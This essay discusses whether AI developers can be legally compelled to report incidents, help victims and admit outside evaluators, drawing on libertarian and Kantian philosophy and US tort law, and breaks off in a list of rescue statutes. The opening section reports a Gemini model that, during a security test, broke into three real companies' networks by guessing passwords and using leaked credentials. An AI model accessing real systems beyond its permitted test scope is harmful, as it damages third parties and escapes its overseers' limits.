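# Can AI developers be legally compelled to report, assist and give access?

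## What it means to enforce a duty to act

Most of the rules that courts enforce between strangers are prohibitions, such as those against injury, trespass and deceit. A smaller set requires people to act, and governments have begun to write such rules for companies that develop advanced AI systems. A developer may have to report a dangerous incident, help the people dealing with the harm, or let outsiders examine a model. A state's ability to compel these actions depends on the law and on whether anyone would notice a breach. Whether it is morally permissible to compel them is a question for philosophy.

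Google met the question in the summer of 2026. In May the security firm Irregular was testing how well one of Google's Gemini models could hack. Irregular had pointed the model at an invented company that shared its name with a real one, and had left internet access open by mistake. The model got into the systems of three real companies, once by guessing passwords and twice by using login details that it found in public online repositories. Irregular told Google at the end of July, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), and Google disclosed nothing to the public until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google's reason was that nobody had come to harm. By its account the model broke off each time once it had worked out that the systems were real, and the company compared the episode to a "bug bounty", a scheme in which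 a firm pays outsiders to find flaws in its software. (The comparison is a weak one, since a firm that offers a bounty has invited the search.)

A Google spokesperson said that the company had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Anyone who thinks that Google had a duty to speak therefore has to specify whether it should have told the three companies, a government agency or everybody. Not telling the public may well have been lawful. In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad legal requirement in the United States to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that finds such behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it unless the incident also exposes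 data, affects investors, hurts consumers or falls under the rules of a particular industry.

### Positive and negative duties

A negative duty is a duty not to do something, such as injure, trespass or deceive. A positive duty is a duty to do something, such as report, help or open a system to inspection. Philosophers sort rights in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry, a negative right entitles its holder to non-interference, and a positive right entitles its holder to some good or service.

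A duty to act differs from a prohibition in that a developer cannot comply with it by doing nothing at the time it applies. This is a better test than the rule's wording. "Do not deploy a model without testing it" reads like a prohibition and "test a model before deploying it" reads like a command, but a developer can break either rule only by deploying an untested model, and can comply with both by not deploying the model at all. By contrast, once an incident has happened, a developer that does nothing will break both "report it within 72 hours" and "do not let 72 hours pass without a report".

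Even this test gives odd results for someone who is already in motion. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, by the law professors Abraham and Kendrick, starts with a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car. A driver who fails to brake and a bystander who fails to help have both done nothing at that moment, but American tort law, which covers civil wrongs that people can sue over, holds only the driver liable. Courts treat the driver as having created a risk and the bystander as having merely failed to reduce one. The paper concludes that even the textbook examples show little real distinction between acting and failing to act, and that other factors decide who is liable.

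One can accept the example without going that far. The driver has a positive duty to brake because he has a negative duty not to run people over, and braking is how he keeps it. The same may be true of a developer that has to shut down a model attacking someone's network, because shutting it down ends something the developer started.

Reporting is harder to place, because a report often comes after the dangerous conduct is over. A case that philosophers call Poisoner, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* entry discusses, has this structure. In the morning a woman puts poison in a teapot from which one man drinks every afternoon, and unless she warns him now he will die. Her silence would not be a second poisoning. Nor is she a bystander. The philosopher Jason Hanna argues that her position lies between the two, and he supports this with a pair of variations:

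- Suppose she can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. Intuitively she must warn the man, whereas a person with no part in either danger should save the five.
- Suppose five people are about to drink, and she can reach them only by driving over an innocent person who lies unconscious on the road. Intuitively she may not. Yet if staying silent were the same as killing, she would be choosing between killing five and killing one, and ought to drive on.

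Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, argues that anyone who sees a child drowning in a pond ought to wade in, but that the person who pushed the child in, even by accident, has a stronger reason to do so. She adds that this extra reason does not show that the ordinary reason to help was weak.

It isn't obvious which of these people a developer resembles. Google built the model, Irregular left the connection open, and the model guessed the password. Fiona Woollard, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design or use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet. If she is right, part of the argument about AI developers is about which conventions to adopt, and the facts of an incident cannot settle that part.

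### Three senses of "enforceable"

People who disagree about whether a duty is enforceable are often talking about different things.

A duty is morally enforceable if others may rightly compel its performance, by force or by the threat of a penalty. Many real duties are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* entry gives the example of a duty to see your mother on her birthday. You may do wrong by staying away, but nobody may drag you there or punish you afterwards. A duty is legally enforceable if the law provides a remedy or sanction for breaching it. A duty is effective in practice if authorities detect and penalise breaches often enough to change how others behave.

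A duty can have one of these properties without the rest. A state could order developers to report every intrusion by a model under test and fine those that don't, but give no official the power to inspect their records. The duty would be legally enforceable from the day the statute took effect. It would probably change little, because the developer and its contractor may be the only ones who know about an intrusion, and even the company whose systems were breached may never notice. The fine also wouldn't show that the state may rightly compel the report, since a legislature can fine people for breaking duties the state has no right to enforce, such as a duty to make a birthday visit.

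Companies can also face pressure to disclose when they have no legal duty to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar incidents by September, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not. A large company may fear bad press more than a small fine, but Google made a public statement only after a newspaper already had the story.

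Official requests also belong in this category. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. A week later three federal agencies published ten practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin that covers both, describes the practices as voluntary. A company faces no sanction merely for ignoring a voluntary practice or a public appeal.

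Complying with a duty to act generally takes more effort or money than complying with a duty to refrain, but the difference is much smaller when it comes to enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a legal system that protects citizens against assault may need more money than a welfare system that provides them with assistance. Reporting duties pose a more specific problem because outsiders may not know that a report is missing, whereas an assault leaves a victim who can complain.

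### The tools of enforcement

The law has several ways to put pressure on someone who will not act, and they suit duties to act unequally well.

Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the person harmed. The claimant must know about the wrong and prove a loss, so damages do little about a company whose silence has hurt nobody in particular. A fine, or civil penalty, goes to the state and can be imposed even if nobody has suffered a loss. A fine's force depends on its size. Merken and Scarcella describe a California law that applies to AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Other statutes allow much larger sums. In October a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in civil penalties over deceptive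 statements about privacy and other practices, though Meta has said that it will appeal.

A criminal conviction adds stigma and, for individuals, the possibility of prison. Prosecutors usually have to prove the accused's state of mind. According to Merken and Scarcella, the US Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and computer-crime statutes against a developer by arguing that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system's misconduct.

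All of these respond to a breach after it has happened. But a company that has breached a duty to act can often still perform it, and other tools press it to do so. A daily penalty grows until the company complies, so at some point delay costs more than compliance. A court order requires a named party to do something specific by a deadline. Disobeying it is contempt of court, for which a judge can impose fines or, for individuals, jail. A regulator can also deny market access by keeping a product off the market, or removing it, until the company complies. This can be the strongest threat of all for a company that earns much of its revenue in that market.

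Consumer protection law can also push companies towards disclosure indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and these might include concealing known dangers while presenting a system as safe. The underlying duty is a negative one, not to deceive, and it is less effective against a developer that has made no claims about safety.

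### Reporting, assistance and access

The duties at issue for AI developers are of three kinds, which differ in who can demand performance. In the standard analysis of rights, one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other owes that person a duty to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages, for instance, so she can insist on them or waive them. If a developer owes the company whose systems its model entered a duty to give notice, that company is the natural one to complain or to waive the duty, but if the developer owes it only to the state, the company may have no say.

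A reporting duty requires a developer to tell someone about an event. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes one on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours or, in some cases, 24, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Other reporting duties aren't specific to AI. Federal securities rules give public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they determine that it is material to investors, and all fifty states require notice to individuals when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. Each law defines a reportable incident differently, so a single intrusion by a model could trigger several of them or none. A reporting duty is also a form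 of compelled disclosure, a legal requirement to state or publish information one would rather withhold, which raises free speech questions under the US Constitution.

An assistance duty might require a developer to give logs to the company whose network its model entered, trace what the model did there, or do technical work for an investigator. The claim may belong to the injured party or to a public authority. Assisting tends to be more demanding than reporting, because it occupies skilled staff for as long as the problem lasts, and nobody can predict how long that will be.

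An access duty requires a developer to let an outside evaluator test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or to let an auditor check whether the company follows its own safety rules. The developer normally owes this duty to a regulator, even when a private firm does the examining. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The evaluator also needs accounts, computing time and someone to answer questions, and the developer gives up part of its ordinary right to keep outsiders away from its property. Several bipartisan federal proposals would make audits, incident reports and evaluations before deployment compulsory, but none had become law by November 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

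The most direct challenge to all three kinds of duty is the non-interference thesis, which holds that only negative duties and duties a person has agreed to are morally enforceable. Its main defenders, libertarian philosophers, usually add that a person who has wronged someone may be made to put it right.

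## The case for enforcing only duties not to interfere, and the replies

Libertarians who accept the non-interference thesis disagree about why it is true. Robert Nozick argued from the fact that people have separate lives, Murray Rothbard from each person's ownership of himself, and Jan Narveson from the rules that self-interested people would agree to. A reply that works against one of these arguments may not work against the others. All three can accept that a developer behaves badly when it hides a dangerous incident, but they would still deny that anyone may force it to speak unless it has wronged somebody or promised to speak.

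### Nozick's side constraints

Much of the modern debate goes back to Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. His argument has roughly four steps:

- Each person has only one life, separate from everyone else's. When one person loses so that others can gain, nobody exists who experiences both the loss and the gain.
- A benefit to some people therefore cannot justify sacrificing someone else. In Nozick's words, "no moral balancing act can take place among us".
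- Rights are side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. They are not themselves goals to maximise. The police may not frame an innocent man to calm a mob, even if framing him would prevent five murders.
- Forcing someone to help others uses that person's time or property for ends he has not chosen, so his rights forbid it.

LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* explains that Nozick therefore allowed only a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. Such a state could punish a developer for defrauding its customers by lying about an incident, but not for keeping quiet about it. Nozick also thought that enforcing positive duties would require "continuous interference with people's lives". Gilabert (2006), in *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson’s Libertarian Challenge*, quotes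 this phrase as the classic form of the objection. The objection is stronger against a standing right to inspect a developer's models than against a duty to send a notice when something goes wrong.

The argument is weakest at its last step. The idea of a side constraint explains how rights work, but not which rights people have. Someone who believes in a right to easy rescue could treat that right as a side constraint too, so that nobody may leave a child to drown in a pond for the sake of some greater good. Nozick's defenders can answer that a person can respect everyone's negative rights at once by keeping still, while a rescuer who finds two drowning children may be able to save only one. Such conflicts are a good reason to limit positive duties, but not to reject those that seldom conflict. Reporting is one of these, since a company that has had two incidents can report both.

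In *Basic Rights* (1980), Henry Shue disputed a different assumption, that a right against assault gives other people only duties not to interfere. He argued that every basic right brings duties to avoid depriving people of what the right protects, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those who have already been deprived. A right to physical security is worth little if nobody has to staff or pay for a police force.

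Gilabert similarly argues that the duty not to assault people is precise, because each of us owes it to everyone all the time, whereas the duty to protect people from assault leaves open who must protect whom. A society has to build institutions that turn this second duty into specific duties for police officers, lawyers and taxpayers. A reporting statute makes the duty to report incidents specific in the same way when it names the companies, the events and the deadline.

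Nozick can reply that a right against assault is a claim only on would-be attackers, and that people who also want protection can buy it. But his minimal state protects everyone in its territory, including those who cannot afford it. He justified this as compensation, since the state stops people from enforcing their rights themselves. Other libertarians think he should have given up the state instead.

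### Rothbard and the ban on starting force

Rothbard held that each person owns his body and whatever he has justly acquired. He held that nobody may initiate force against a person or his property, but that force may be used in response to force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as an analysis of law in which everything a state enacts is morally equivalent to any other threat of force.

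In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard concluded from this principle that the law may not compel parents even to feed their children. He treated whether they have a moral duty to do so as a separate question. In *For a New Liberty* (1973), he called for an end to compulsory testimony, arguing that a court that summons a witness forces labour out of someone who has committed no crime.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. The same book contains the best-known list of positive acts that people may rightly be compelled to perform, and giving evidence in court comes first. The list also includes bearing a fair share of the common defence and of other joint work that society needs, and some acts of individual beneficence, such as saving a life. Mill thought that people can harm others by inaction as well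 as by action and are answerable for both. But he wanted more caution about inaction, with people held to account for failing to prevent harm only as an exception.

An incident report is like testimony in that one party knows something a public body needs in order to protect others, and telling it usually takes little effort. Rothbard would reject both duties, which is consistent, but anyone who accepts the witness summons needs some other reason to reject the report. The two differ in that a witness usually speaks about someone else's conduct, in a dispute that has already started and under a judge's supervision, whereas a developer has to report on itself before anyone has complained. These differences seem to me better reasons for safeguards, such as limits on how a prosecutor can use the report, than for having no duty.

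Some philosophers have tried to fit a small positive right into libertarianism itself. In Maloberti (2009), *Libertarianism and the Possibility of the Legitimate State*, the worry is that the classical theory rules out every possible state, however terrible life without one might be. Maloberti's remedy is a "samaritan right", a right to use coercion to obtain help. It exists only under four conditions:

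- The situation is truly dire.
- The person in danger is not at fault for it.
- The help is strictly necessary, so that no voluntary solution is available.
- The help costs the person who gives it no more than a reasonably small amount.

Katz (2009) replied in the same journal, *Libertarian Papers*, with *Why Libertarians Should Reject Positive Rights*. He meets the intuition about the drowning child with a rival intuition, that he may do as he likes with his own body and property. His more interesting objection is that anyone who uses force to secure a right must first know that the right exists, and the right to be helped exists only if helping would be a small burden. But the burden is subjective, because it depends on what the helper would rather be doing, which only he knows. Kneeling by a pond could be agony for someone with arthritis, or could break a religious rule. If the enforcer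 asks, an unwilling helper will answer that the burden is heavy, and no one can prove him wrong. A helper who admits that the burden is small has in effect volunteered. So the right applies only to people who agree to it, and Katz concludes that it isn't an enforceable right.

Maloberti answered in *Libertarianism and Positive Rights* (2009) that the issue is whether a person's claim about how much a rescue would burden him is believable. A man could say that wet clothes were too great a sacrifice for a baby's life, but others have good reason to think that he values such things much as everyone else does. Maloberti conceded another point to Katz. His original article had suggested that people can't be morally required to be heroes, so someone in danger can't be required to refrain from forcing a bystander to help. Katz noticed that this argument doesn't cover a baby, who couldn't force anybody.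 Maloberti fell back on a broader argument, drawn from the libertarians Loren Lomasky and Eric Mack, that rights exist partly because people can reasonably refuse to make large sacrifices for others. It would be odd if those rights required someone to accept the loss of his life so that another person could avoid a trivial sacrifice.

Maloberti's argument is more convincing than Katz's, especially when applied to companies. A company's costs are mostly staff time, money and lost business, and an accountant can check much of that. Katz's objection still applies when a developer says that opening a model to outsiders would reveal its trade secrets, because outsiders may be unable to judge that claim without seeing the secrets. The four conditions are also strict. An incident report is seldom the only thing that could save someone from a dire fate, and the right would never arise if developers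 disclosed voluntarily.

Others have questioned whether self-ownership leads to Rothbard's conclusion. Spafford (2022), in *Self-Ownership and the Duty to Assist*, argues that the idea cannot do all four things libertarians want from it, which are to give everyone the same rights, make those rights as strong as possible, make them determinate, and explain why nobody has a duty to assist. Bryan (2020), in *Duty-Sensitive Self-Ownership*, defends a weaker version, in which people have a special authority over their own bodies but without the stringency that he finds implausible in the usual theories. If duties can limit even a person's authority over their own body, as the name of Bryan's view suggests, a company will struggle to claim absolute authority over its server logs.

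### Narveson's contract

Narveson asks which rules rational people would accept given their actual interests. He avoids relying on intuitions because people's intuitions differ. His standard is mutual advantage, by which one arrangement is better than another if it makes everyone concerned better off. A ban on force easily meets this standard. Almost anyone can use force and almost everyone would suffer if others did, so people have reason to rule it out except in response to force.

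Narveson thinks that a rule compelling help does not pass. It takes away a person's choice of whether to help, even though refusing would leave the person in need no worse off than when the chance to help arose. (The common law makes a similar comparison. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, liability generally requires that someone has made another person worse off.) Narveson thinks that people should still help when the burden on them is small, and that others may praise or criticise them accordingly but may not use force.

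The comparison depends heavily on when it is made. If the woman who poisoned the teapot stays silent in the afternoon, she leaves her victim no worse off than he already is, so the comparison alone would excuse her silence. Narveson avoids this result because his standard makes an exception where there is "a prior wrong to correct". Most of what he can say about AI developers depends on how broad that exception is.

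Gilabert accepts Narveson's method for the sake of argument and tries to show that it doesn't yield the thesis. His objection is a dilemma about what the people making the contract know.

If the parties to the contract know their real positions, a rich and strong person will probably never need help that he cannot buy, so he will refuse a compulsory system of aid, as Narveson says. But he may also refuse a full ban on force. He could tell a weaker person to accept a rule that lets him seize some of her property, or face one that lets him seize more. The contract then wouldn't protect even negative rights.

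Now suppose the bargainers don't know who they will be, a condition that Narveson himself uses when he criticises egalitarians. Gilabert compares two schemes for two people. One gives the first person 4 units and the second 6. The other gives them 4.5 and 5.5, where 4.5 is the minimum for meeting basic needs. Gilabert argues that a bargainer who might turn out to be either person would choose the second scheme to avoid any risk of destitution, and would accept compulsory taxes to maintain it, so the contract would include an enforceable positive duty.

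Each scheme averages 5 units per person, so a bargainer who cared only about his expected amount would be indifferent between them. Gilabert therefore also needs the premise that falling below basic needs is especially bad, which hardly anyone would dispute. Narveson would do better to keep assuming that the bargainers know their positions and argue, as Hobbes did, that even the strong are vulnerable enough to want a ban on force. That may be true of individuals, but it is less obviously true of a very large company facing scattered strangers.

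Even so, a duty of notice might pass Narveson's test without anyone having to pretend not to know their own position. A company that builds models also runs networks that another company's model could enter, so it may cause an intrusion or suffer one. All such companies could benefit from a rule that whoever causes an intrusion must promptly tell the victim. A duty to admit inspectors is harder to justify on this basis, because a developer bears the whole burden of its own inspection, though it might well welcome the inspection of its rivals.

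Narveson also claims that voluntary help works so well that compulsion would be unnecessary even if it were permissible. Gilabert points out that Narveson offers no evidence for this, and that Western welfare states met basic needs far better than the private charity that came before them. The philosopher Nicole Hassoun argues from consent in *Authority is Not the (Only) Problem* (Cato Unbound, 2013). She holds that states should secure people's reasonable consent where they can, and that people can consent only if they can reason and plan, which requires enough food, water and health care. She concludes that legitimate states must help their subjects obtain these things. Both arguments show that some positive duties are enforceable, but they concern basic needs, and extending them to a duty to report a software incident would require further argument.

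### Kant on right and virtue

Immanuel Kant's division of duties can look like an older version of the thesis. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he separated duties of right, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue, which they may not, and he counted beneficence as a duty of virtue. He held that coercion is rightful when it removes an obstacle to someone's freedom, as when the police stop a kidnapper.

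Kant's reason doesn't help the libertarian much. A duty of virtue requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, which nobody can force another person to do. But the law can force people to perform outward acts, whatever their motives. A reporting statute requires a developer only to send the report, not to care about the people affected. Kant also held that the state may tax the wealthy to support those who cannot support themselves, and he treated this as a matter of right. Interpreters dispute whether he based this on what the poor are owed or only on what preserves the state. On either reading, he accepted some enforceable duties to act. Kant therefore supports the claim that only duties of right are enforceable, but not the further claim that they are all negative.

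Valentini, in *Social Samaritan Justice*, works within this Kantian picture. She takes duties of justice to protect each person's equal sphere of freedom, and holds that it is not wrong to enforce them. She asks when a duty to help becomes a duty of justice, and starts with a case from Hurricane Sandy in October 2012. Glenda Moore was driving away from the storm on Staten Island when her car got stuck and the current carried off her two small sons. She knocked on several doors for help, but nobody gave it, and the boys drowned. New York law did not penalize those who refused. Three months later Congress approved $51 billion in aid for the hurricane's victims, funded by compulsory taxes. Valentini asks why a state may compel people to give money to victims but not to open the door to one.

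Valentini thinks that anyone who could easily have helped Moore ought to have done so, but doubts that this alone gave Moore a right to their help. She imagines two travellers, only one of whom has hired a local guide. Both get hurt, and the guide can easily help both. He ought to help both, but only his client can claim that help as a right. A right against a particular person usually comes from a relationship with that person, and being nearby does not create such a relationship.

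Arthur Ripstein, whose account of Kant Valentini draws on, traces the duty to citizenship. He argues that citizens owe it to society to support just institutions, and that this sometimes means helping where the emergency services cannot. Valentini thinks he identifies the wrong victim, because the neighbours wronged Moore rather than society at large. Humanity as a whole cannot owe the duty either, because it is not organised enough to be an agent.

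Valentini's own view, "Qualified Social Samaritanism", gives citizens in need an enforceable right to help from the state, unless they recklessly caused their own need. Bystanders sometimes have to carry out this duty for the state, when doing so is not too burdensome. The state owes the help because it imposes a single system of rules on everyone, and that system would not respect people's equal freedom if it left some of them helpless when others could easily assist. Valentini also suggests tax deductions for rescuers, so that people who happen to be nearby don't bear more than their fair share.

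Valentini adapts an argument against all enforceable duties to help from the philosopher H. M. Malm. According to this argument, a legislature has to decide which burdens excuse a person from helping, and any such decision ranks people's values. If one passer-by ignores an injured woman because he is due in church, and another because she has a shift at an animal sanctuary, a law that excuses only the first treats religion as more important than animals. Valentini answers that every law ranks values to some degree. A ban on murder frustrates an environmental extremist who believes in killing for the planet, but hardly anyone thinks the ban is unfair to him.

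Valentini's account is attractive when applied to developers because the state has a duty to protect people from intrusions, and often only the developer can tell it about them. One complication is that victims may have been careless. But it seems too harsh to say that the companies whose login details Gemini found online brought the trouble on themselves. Valentini has rampant or repeated recklessness in mind, and the customers whose data those passwords protected had done nothing careless.

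Valentini's account also applies only within a state, because it rests on shared membership of one, while a model can break into a network in any country. She does recognise duties of justice between foreigners where one party's actions foreseeably and avoidably undermine another's freedom, and a developer whose model attacks a foreign company may well have such a duty. But that duty would arise from what the developer did, so the argument would no longer need an enforceable duty to help strangers.

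### Barry and McTernan's puzzle

Both sides assume that some principle separates enforceable duties from the rest. In *A Puzzle of Enforceability*, Barry and McTernan (2022) looked for such a principle and found none that they could accept. They start from the idea that a person in a monogamous marriage has a duty to be faithful, but nobody may force them to be. Some people think that duties to help others in severe need are also real but unenforceable.

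Barry and McTernan try three strategies. The first is to find a feature that makes a duty enforceable, but they reject every candidate they consider. The second is to deny that any duty is truly unenforceable and to explain the apparent differences by who may enforce each duty and how, which they find largely unsuccessful. The third is to appeal to the wider social costs of enforcing certain kinds of duty. They think this holds some promise, though it requires moral commitments that many would contest.

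The marriage example is awkward for libertarians. Fidelity is a negative duty that the spouses have agreed to, so it belongs to both classes of duty that the non-interference thesis treats as open to enforcement. The thesis does not strictly imply that every duty in those classes is enforceable. But if some negative duties are unenforceable too, enforceability must depend at least partly on something other than whether a duty is negative or positive, and that other factor might also make a few positive duties enforceable.

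If social cost is the right test, whether to impose these duties on developers is largely a practical question. Enforcing a reporting duty means giving officials some power to inspect company records, and it may encourage developers to test less so that they have less to report. A legislature can measure and reduce these social costs, and they would not show that such duties are unenforceable in principle.

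### Does creating a risk bring reporting within the duty not to harm?

Nozick's followers, as Gilabert describes them, accept forced assistance when it compensates for a harm the person caused, and Narveson makes an exception for prior wrongs. An advocate of reporting can build on this. A developer has a negative duty not to break into other people's networks, either directly or through a model it runs. Suppose its model breaks in and copies passwords. The harm can keep growing for as long as the passwords work, and the victim can stop it only if it learns of the break-in. Telling the victim is then part of ending the harm, just as a driver may have to brake to avoid running someone over.

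Rothbard's principles supply a strong argument against compelling developers to report. He allowed force only against an overt act that threatens someone directly and immediately. Building or testing a model that might escape control is not such an act, and if every risk counted as aggression, driving a car or lighting a stove would count too. Once someone has suffered harm, the wrongdoer owes restitution to the victim, who can demand it or waive it. Under these principles, neither the state nor the public has its own claim to a report.

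The first half of that answer goes too far. It would seem to let a man keep crates of explosives in a block of flats until he lit the fuse. Nozick thought that people may prohibit an activity that only might harm them, if they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who is barred from driving. If a state may ban a risky activity on those terms, it can presumably take the milder step of allowing the activity on condition that those who engage in it report what goes wrong.

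The second half is right, and it narrows what the argument from risk creation can support. In the Google case it supports telling the three companies, assuming that Google and not only its contractor Irregular created the danger. It gives weaker support to telling the authorities, who would need to be acting for the victims or for others still at risk. A statement to the general public is further away again. And if a model behaves dangerously in a test but never leaves the test environment, there is no victim to repair. A duty to report that event has to rest on preventing future harm, so it needs something like Nozick's view of risk. A duty to admit evaluators before anything has gone wrong needs it even more. (American courts have long distinguished people who create a danger from people who come across one, and the tort cases in the next section show how.)

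### Does a corporation have a claim to be left alone?

Nozick's argument is about people, but the frontier developers are companies. He connected rights with the ability to give one's life meaning by shaping it according to a plan. Essential Scholars (2022), a guide to Nozick's thought, concludes from this that side constraints protect our capacity to form life plans and act on them. A corporation has strategies, but it has no life to make meaningful, and it owes its separate legal personality to the state. It therefore looks odd for a corporation to claim the same freedom from the state as a human being.

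Valentini treats corporations, like states and universities, as organised enough to be moral agents and therefore to have duties. But having duties does not by itself give a corporation the rights that Nozick ascribed to individuals. A corporation could rightly be blamed for hiding an incident and still have no right of its own against being compelled to reveal it.

A libertarian will reply that coercing a corporation always means coercing people. A fine takes money from shareholders, and an order to assist takes up particular engineers' time. Robert Hessen developed this argument in *In Defense of the Corporation* (1979), which describes a corporation as a web of contracts between individuals, who do not lose their rights by acting together. In his view, the state merely registers what they have agreed. Even limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they have invested,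 is something lenders could accept by contract.

This is persuasive about lenders but not about strangers. A company whose network a model has entered never agreed to limit the liability of the developer's shareholders. In *Power and Market* (1970), Rothbard called limited liability for torts an illegitimate special privilege, though he thought torts accounted for little of a corporation's debts. They may account for more when a developer's model can harm people who have no contract with the developer. If the public carries part of that risk, it has some claim to know how large it is.

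The reply also exaggerates how far a duty on the company falls on individuals. The engineer who has to write the report agreed to do the company's work and, unlike a conscript, can resign. But the corporate form only weakens an objection to enforcement. It does not establish that the company has a duty to report, and it is irrelevant to a developer who trains a model under his own name.

### Is a condition on selling a product compulsion?

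Instead of ordering developers to report incidents and admit evaluators, governments could make agreeing to do so a condition of selling a model. This arguably forces no developer to act, because one that dislikes the terms can stay out of the market.

Libertarians reject the comparison with a landlord because the landlord owns the flat, while the state does not own the market. On their view, a willing seller and a willing buyer have every right to trade, and an official who lets them do so only if the seller first opens its laboratory is threatening to stop them by force. Telling the developer that it is free not to sell is like blocking someone's front door, demanding a fee to let her out, and telling her that she is free to stay at home. A cloud provider or an insurer that insists on outside testing, by contrast, is withholding only its own services, and libertarians will agree that a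 court may enforce the contract if the developer signs it.

Nozick argued in *Coercion* (1969) that whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how it compares with what would otherwise happen, and in some cases with what ought to happen. The blocked door is a threat because the woman was entitled to leave. The disagreement is therefore about whether the developer was entitled to sell the model without conditions. If selling it would expose third parties to a serious danger that they haven't accepted, the developer had no such entitlement, and the state takes nothing from it by setting terms that reduce the danger. If the model is harmless, the libertarian is right that the condition is a threat.

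The market-condition argument therefore depends on the argument from risk creation, and it justifies only conditions related to the risk. A government that made developers fund an opera house before they could sell a chatbot would be using its control of the market to extract something it had no claim to. A demand for information unrelated to safety would be open to the same objection.

A condition on sale also applies only to companies that want to sell, but a model can do harm in testing, as Gemini did. A developer that keeps its most capable models for internal use could refuse every condition on sale and go on running them. A state that wanted reports from that developer would have to order it to provide them.

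## Duties to rescue and to warn in tort law

Under the common law, which most of the United States and Canada inherited from England, a person who finds a stranger in danger generally has no legal duty to help, however easy helping would be. A well-known example is *Yania v. Bigan*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1959. Joseph Yania, who ran a strip mine, had gone to see another operator, John Bigan, on business. Bigan asked him to help start a pump to drain a trench that held eight to ten feet of water. Yania jumped into the trench and drowned. His widow claimed that Bigan had taunted him into jumping and then done nothing to save him.

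The court ruled for Bigan. Yania was a grown man who knew mines, so words alone could not have forced him into the water. Bigan had a moral obligation to go to his rescue, but he had a legal one only if he was legally responsible for putting Yania in danger. (On the widow's account Bigan was hardly a bystander, so one can accept the court's rule and still doubt the result.)

Defenders of the rule that there is no general duty to rescue appeal to liberty and to the difficulty of knowing whom to sue. If a hundred people on a beach watch a man drown, there is no obvious reason to sue one of them rather than another. This second argument is weak when only one company has the evidence of a danger.

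### The exceptions

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, sets out the rule and its exceptions in sections 37 to 44. Courts often follow it, though they don't have to. Under section 37, someone whose conduct has not created a risk of physical or emotional harm to another person owes that person no duty of care unless one of the later sections applies. Someone whose conduct did create the risk already owes a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, whether or not an exception applies.

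Section 38 lets a court base a duty on a statute that requires people to act for someone else's protection. Section 39 applies when a person's earlier conduct, even if it was not wrongful, creates a continuing risk of physical harm of a type characteristic of that conduct. That person must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm. In *Simonsen v. Thorin* (1931), the Nebraska Supreme Court held that a driver who had knocked a pole into the street through no fault of his own had to remove it or warn other motorists.

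Section 39 is the legal counterpart of the moral argument from risk creation, but it is narrower because it covers only physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to tangible property. A model that copies passwords from a company's network usually causes financial loss, so the section would give the company little help. It would fit much better if the model had interfered with a hospital's equipment.

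Section 40 covers special relationships with the person in danger. A railway owes a duty of care to its passengers, a hotel to its guests and a school to its students. Section 41 covers special relationships with the person who poses the danger. For example, a parent has to control a young child, and a prison its inmates. Section 41 also lists mental-health professionals and their patients, largely because of the *Tarasoff* case discussed below.

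Sections 42 to 44 cover people who have started to help. Someone who takes on a service he knows will reduce a risk to others must perform it with reasonable care if doing it badly would increase the risk, or if somebody relies on him. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a customer fell ill in a New York department store. The staff put her in the infirmary and left her for six hours without medical care, and she died. The store may have owed her nothing at first, but moving her to the infirmary had kept her away from other people who might have called an ambulance.

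Most of these exceptions fit the non-interference thesis fairly well. The driver has to deal with a danger he caused, and railways and hotels take on their duties when they accept a customer. A libertarian could support enforcing many of these duties. The thesis is harder to reconcile with a duty to protect a third party who has no relationship with the defendant, and with statutes that require strangers to help.

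### Places that punish failure to rescue

Several jurisdictions have replaced the common-law rule, in whole or in part, with a criminal offence:

- **Vermont** requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, unless doing so would be dangerous or would interfere with important duties to others, or someone else is already helping. The maximum fine is $100.
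- **Germany** punishes failure to help in an accident or emergency under section 323c of its Criminal Code, with up to a year in prison or a fine. The help must be necessary, and it must be reasonable to expect it of the person.
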